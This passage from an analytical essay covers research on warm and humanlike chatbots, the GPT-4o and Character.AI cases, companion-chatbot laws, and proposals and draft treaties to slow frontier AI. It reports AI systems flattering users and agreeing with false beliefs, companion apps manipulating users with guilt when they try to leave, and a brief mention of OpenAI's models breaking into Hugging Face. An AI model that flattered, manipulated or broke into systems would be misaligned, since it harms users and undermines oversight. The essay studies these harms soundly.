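The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Stanford formula may not measure what people mean by "humanlike." When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. Someone who asks for a more humanlike AI may want one that follows the conversation better, which a company can provide without giving the AI feelings.

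The same study casts doubt on Suleyman's plan, because forbidding a chatbot to claim feelings may not stop people from attributing them to it. The researchers had told the chatbot not to claim human characteristics, and participants knew it was a machine, yet 75% still rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the most humanlike version of the chatbot had a name and a human icon, wrote informally, varied its speed and showed warmth. People sent it more messages than they sent the plainest version, though the effect was small. They did not trust it more in a game where they could entrust it with points. Results varied by country. Brazilians were keener to use a more humanlike chatbot again, while Japanese participants were less keen on one that had a humanlike name and style without the extra warmth. Only about 100 people per country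 used each version, so these differences are only suggestive.

### Warmth, flattery and mistakes

A friendly tone would be easier to give up if it made answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

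The original models were wrong 4–35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm models were wrong more often on all four tests, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. When users stated a mistaken belief, the warm models were wrong 11 points more often than the originals, often because they agreed with the belief.

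Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies to check whether any retraining would do the same damage. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models, apart from one small one, kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests might not notice the problem.

A colder assistant can therefore be the more effective product, if judged by how often its answers are correct. But the experiment used simple training methods on models that are now old, and the paper does not claim that every way of making a model warm causes more errors. It suggests training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. If that works, companies could fix the errors without making their assistants colder.

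Flattery is a harder case, because users reward it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the flattering version became 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends.

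Across the experiments, people also rated flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, and those who had received them from an AI were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest", so they were unlikely to look for a competing model that would disagree with them.

One of the experiments varied tone and flattery separately. About 800 people read a reply that was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, and that either supported or criticised what they had done. The humanlike tone had no significant effect on how people rated the answer's quality, on their willingness to return or on how right they felt. Flattery affected all three. This supports the counterargument that some humanlike traits add little, at least for a single piece of advice. It also means a company could make its chatbot sound like a machine and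 keep the harmful flattery. Cheng and colleagues doubted that the market would correct this, because developers benefit from the flattery.

### After a month of use

In all of these experiments people judged an answer or a short conversation, but many people talk to the same chatbot for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial long enough to see whether first impressions last. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. Here the trait was "relationship-seeking", which covers jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user as a friend. They made five versions of a Llama model, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants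 talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. The differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful | No significant difference |
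| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Emotional and social health after the month | No significant difference |

People gradually tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones, but those with the warm versions still became more attached. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About one more person fell into that group for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one.

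This explains much of the conflict between the studies. Companies usually train chatbots on people's choices between answers in single conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage. Those choices overstate how much people will enjoy warmth later, and they can't reveal attachment, because it takes weeks to form. They also miss Suleyman's main worry, that people will come to believe AI really is conscious. A month with a warm version made people about 5 points more inclined to believe this, but a single conversation had no such effect.

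People liked moderately warm versions most and extreme warmth was unpopular, so a company could please its customers by removing the most effusive behaviour. Unfortunately, the moderate versions also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was already close to the level with the strongest effects.

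#### Loneliness and dependence

In an earlier four-week trial that looked more closely at loneliness, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

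People talked longest to the engaging voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues first reported that users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than users of text. The advantage shrank with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. These results give little support to the idea that a more businesslike chatbot is safer. But the adjustment is questionable because the voices made people talk longer, and a later revision of the paper reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

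The more consistent finding was that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, since people whose social lives were getting worse may have used the chatbot more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't compare using one with not using one.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. The study was observational and lost almost two thirds of its sample, although the researchers corrected for that loss statistically. By contrast, *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two recent studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human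 contact did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

So it is uncertain how much harm a typical user suffers. It is clearer that a company's losses from making its chatbot less humanlike would depend on what it sells. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the cold versions just as helpful, so a firm that sells help with work would probably lose little. A firm that sells companionship would be giving up its product. Some of these firms use humanlike behavior to hold on to users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes an audit which found that five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as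 making them feel guilty for leaving, and that this kept people talking.

Microsoft is mostly a firm of the first kind, so Suleyman's proposal was easier for it to follow than for Character.AI. Even so, two months after his essay, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated face that reacts to what users tell it.

### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI unintentionally ran the largest test of what happens when a company changes a chatbot's personality. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

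OpenAI's explanation closely fits the experiments. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response. It later withdrew the update even though that version had looked better in its own data. This was a real choice, but OpenAI gave up little by making it, because people were mocking the update and the previous version was popular and ready to use.

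Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In the company's tests, GPT-5 gave flattering answers less than half as often as GPT-4o. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers. A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In October Altman announced that a coming version would act like a friend for users who wanted that.

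OpenAI had removed GPT-4o largely to simplify its product, so its reversal wasn't a collapse of restraint, but it shows how quickly a company can give way when users miss a personality. The users who protested were not typical, though. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured after a month was probably much stronger in people who had talked to GPT-4o for a year. *CoMPASS* cites research that found grief over model changes in an online community of people with AI partners.

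OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite new protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose the model. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people a day. By then users could adjust how warm and enthusiastic the newer models sounded, so OpenAI had replaced the old personality with a choice of new ones. The company also had a legal reason to want the model gone, because several families had sued it, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves.

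### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI made a clearer sacrifice. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

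On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the main thing people used it for. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits that families had brought against them, on undisclosed terms.

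The company made the change voluntarily, but under exceptionally strong pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company also gave up only a limited part of its business. It said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, and it kept the same product for adults. DuPont similarly gave up CFCs when it expected governments to restrict them anyway.

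The ban may not have reduced how much teenagers talk to humanlike AI. Some will have lied about their age, and others could move to another app or a general-purpose chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and most had used general-purpose models. Only 5% had used one designed for the purpose.

### Laws that bind rivals too

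A law can remove the competitive disadvantage of limiting a chatbot. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws to regulate companion chatbots. It covers AI that responds in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship with a user, with exceptions such as customer-service bots.

Under SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

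The law hardly limits humanlike behaviour itself. An earlier draft would have restricted reward schemes that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. Disclosure may not change much either. In one of the flattery experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but the advice swayed their judgement just as much.

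China has gone further. Its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft forbade companies from designing services to replace human contact or create dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave that the chatbot could not obstruct. The second requirement would outlaw the guilt-inducing farewells the audit found. The final version bans virtual partners and relatives for minors.

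A rule against designing for dependence comes much closer to Suleyman's proposal than a reminder does, but it is harder to enforce. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the moderately warm models that created the most attachment were also the best liked, so a company could truthfully say it was only trying to please its users. Neither law can do much about people who build their own companion from a freely available model, which Suleyman expected to be easy.

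There is little evidence yet of what either law has achieved. The Chinese measures have been in force for less than five months. Companies in California don't have to file their first annual reports until July 2027, and those reports will show how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, which doesn't measure how attached its users have become.

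## Proposals to slow AI, and the precedents they rely on

Neither California's law nor China's rules on companion chatbots slow the development of the underlying models. When Katja Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022, few people were proposing a slowdown. Even researchers who feared that AI might kill everyone mostly hoped to build a safe version first, and many thought slowing down was too ambitious to discuss. Less than four years later, the heads of four leading AI companies asked for a slowdown.

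### Whether AI is an arms race

Critics had told Grace that if careful companies and countries slowed down, reckless ones would win. She replied that this describes an arms race, and that AI may be a different game. In her arms race, two players start with 10 units each. Building weapons uses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. To represent AI, she added a 50% chance that both players lose everything if either one builds. The table shows one player's expected result.

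| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds, no risk of disaster | +9 | −1 |
| Player builds, 50% risk of disaster | −1 | −6 |

In an ordinary arms race, as in the release game, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. When the race also carries a risk of disaster, each player does best by copying the rival. If both hold back, neither gains by cheating, so they need to reassure each other but don't need to threaten punishment.

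The result depends on the numbers, which Grace admitted she had made up. With her payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile only when the chance of disaster passes 45%. At 10%, a common expert estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, both players would build. But Grace counted disaster as a loss of 10 units, and extinction is surely worse than that. If it counted as a loss of 100, holding back together would be stable even at 10%.

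The argument therefore depends on how dangerous each leader thinks AI is. If one leader dismisses the danger and builds AI, the other's best response is to build it too.

Grace also argued that people often slow down valuable technologies. For example, the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. As in many of her examples, a regulator stopped developers who might otherwise have gone ahead. This shows that a technology can be slowed, but it is little evidence of whether companies will do so willingly.

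She argued that even a year or two of delay would give safety researchers more time and politics a chance to change, in answer to those who thought any delay would be too short to matter. She was undecided about whether to save the slowdown until models are nearly dangerous, when safety work may be most productive because researchers can study those models.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

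In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The next prominent letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for much less. It appeared on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had 1,224 signatories, as Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records.

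The letter said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract so many signatories. Signing also did not commit their employers to anything.

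The tone changed over the summer. In early September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on safety to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay that led to the antitrust suit. It proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls.

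Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman later said that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join, saying it was up to each company to make its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). A voluntary agreement without Meta would have the same weakness as the Japanese horsepower ceiling, which did not cover foreign carmakers.

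Amodei also put a limit on his proposal. If democracies slow down by more than the American lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". The proposal amounts to burning a lead on a national scale, and he later estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

#### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on the idea. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

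The most novel part of the proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. It would make Anthropic's 14-day waiting period a legal requirement for every frontier company and lengthen it to perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could extend it further. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

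Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. They assumed the law would take effect in January 2027. Gould and Bostock, who used the same model, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days.

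These delays are short enough to fit mostly within the American lead over China, so the competition argument is weaker against the waiting period than against a long pause. But a waiting period this short can't provide the years that some researchers think they need.

### The case for pausing now

Lifland and colleagues welcomed most of Amodei's outline but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, they concluded that the world probably needs an international agreement.

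Under one proposal, the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The proposal's supporters would also prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because they doubt that anyone can yet judge reliably which models are too dangerous.

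Their disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe. His plan might be nearly enough if it takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, no plan that stays within the American lead will work. Because the problem is still unsolved, nobody can say with much confidence which is right.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether a pause would persuade a rival to show restraint too. Separate announcements by each side in the Cold War led to the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, but Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons helped to produce a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly violated. A pause might lead China to negotiate, but any promise it made would still need to be verified.

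### What one draft treaty would require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute work out how such checks could operate. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. An earlier draft of the agreement, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

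Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead an agreement that aims to include every country. Its main limit is on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the calculations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Companies could keep using the models they already had, and safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

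To check compliance, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, though someone with many hidden clusters of this size might get there sooner.

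Inspectors would at first need continual physical access to the monitored chips to see whether a company was training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

The most controversial part of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is a ban on research that makes general AI more capable. They propose it because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match one that the treaty prohibits today. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort,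 action to disrupt their projects.

The treaty could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead, delay useful inventions, risk exposing secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. But they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more than the treaty would.

The plan relies on stopping before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. By 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid.

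### What opponents say

The White House has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Trump, who treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). But his government has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised.

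The worry about China is a reasonable argument against slowing down alone or for too long. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and in Grace's game a player who holds back while the other builds gets the worst result. But the worry doesn't count against an agreement that both countries can verify, and refusing to discuss one makes it harder to find out whether China would accept.

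David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspects the companies' motives. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic's delays that autumn partly met the challenge, although they were short.

His charge fits some parts of Amodei's outline better than others. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. A waiting period that covers only frontier models would instead help companies further behind, which could keep working while the leader waited. A general slowdown could still suit a leader that was short of chips or money. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*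 that AI stocks fell after the September call, so investors did not seem to expect a windfall.

Other critics think slowing model development is the wrong priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume this would lead to superintelligence, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They would reform institutions first, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

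Unlike a treaty, resilience also protects people from models built by those who never signed. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence, and that defenders may be too slow even where they could eventually win. The two approaches are partly compatible, because a delay gives hospitals and software companies longer to prepare. They conflict over long bans on research, which are hard to justify unless one expects something close to superintelligence.

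### What the public wants

Opinion polls suggest that Americans would accept slower AI development. In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, 80% of respondents chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The alternative, developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules, was chosen by 9%. The question did not mention China or any drawback beyond slower progress, so the poll probably overstates support for a slowdown that had other obvious drawbacks.

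The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published its own poll that October. In it, 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until scientists had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The 64% includes both people who might accept a short delay and people who reject the technology entirely. Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

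### How AI compares with the precedents

Advocates and opponents both appeal to history, but few of the technologies they cite resemble AI in the ways that matter most for restraint.

| Case | Developers | Would others see a breach? | Advantage from going ahead | Substitute | Distance from profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many laboratories | Often not | Scientific credit | Safer experiments | About eight years |
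| Motorcycle speed, 1999 | About half a dozen large makers | Yes, in magazine tests | Prestige and some sales | Other selling points | Already on sale |
| CFCs, 1987 | A few large producers | Fairly easily | Modest | New chemicals in prospect | Already on sale |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Two countries | Only after a test | Thought to be huge | Disputed | No commercial use |
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Several countries | Not for many years | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | No commercial use |
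| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large sites yes, internal use no | Possibly huge and fast | Specialised AI for some uses | Already on sale |

The feature of AI that most favours restraint is its dependence on equipment. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, housed in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A government is much more likely to find these chips and data centres than a flask of anthrax.

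Internal use of a new model is much harder to see than a release. A company that wanted to break a waiting period would use the model for its own research without releasing it, and its data centre would look the same from outside. Amodei's speed limit therefore depends on his evaluators. The closest precedent for them is the nuclear industry's INPO, but INPO's members were not competing for customers as AI companies are.

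The other difficulty is money. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output next year, so a serious slowdown would affect many people who have never worked for an AI company. This makes the Asilomar meeting a poor model, even though Grace recommended precautions in its style. Its graded precautions may still be useful, but the biologists' willingness to stop is weak evidence that companies with paying customers would do the same.

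The germ weapons precedent is also misleading because the United States gave up germ weapons but kept nuclear weapons, and no AI company or country has as good a substitute for AI. The 1963 test ban is a better guide to what monitoring can achieve, but governments got round it by testing underground. Developers could similarly get round a treaty that limited large training runs but left research unrestricted. This supports Scher and colleagues' reasoning, whether or not one likes their solution.

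The opponents' analogies have faults too. Failed bans on printing and encryption show how hard it is to ban something cheap that spreads easily, but frontier models are expensive to make. That difference will shrink if the computing needed keeps falling by two thirds a year. The opponents' strongest case is the hydrogen bomb, since fear of a rival defeated a proposal for restraint within three months. But leaders did not expect a hydrogen bomb to escape their control and attack them. If they came to believe that superintelligence might, they would be in Grace's game, where each side has a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

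Among the commercial cases, CFCs are the closest to AI, because a few large companies were already selling the product. DuPont expected its new chemicals to make up for lost CFC sales, and had reason to think they would be more profitable. Specialised AI for medicine or driving might make up for lost sales of general AI in the same way, but nobody has shown that it would earn as much.
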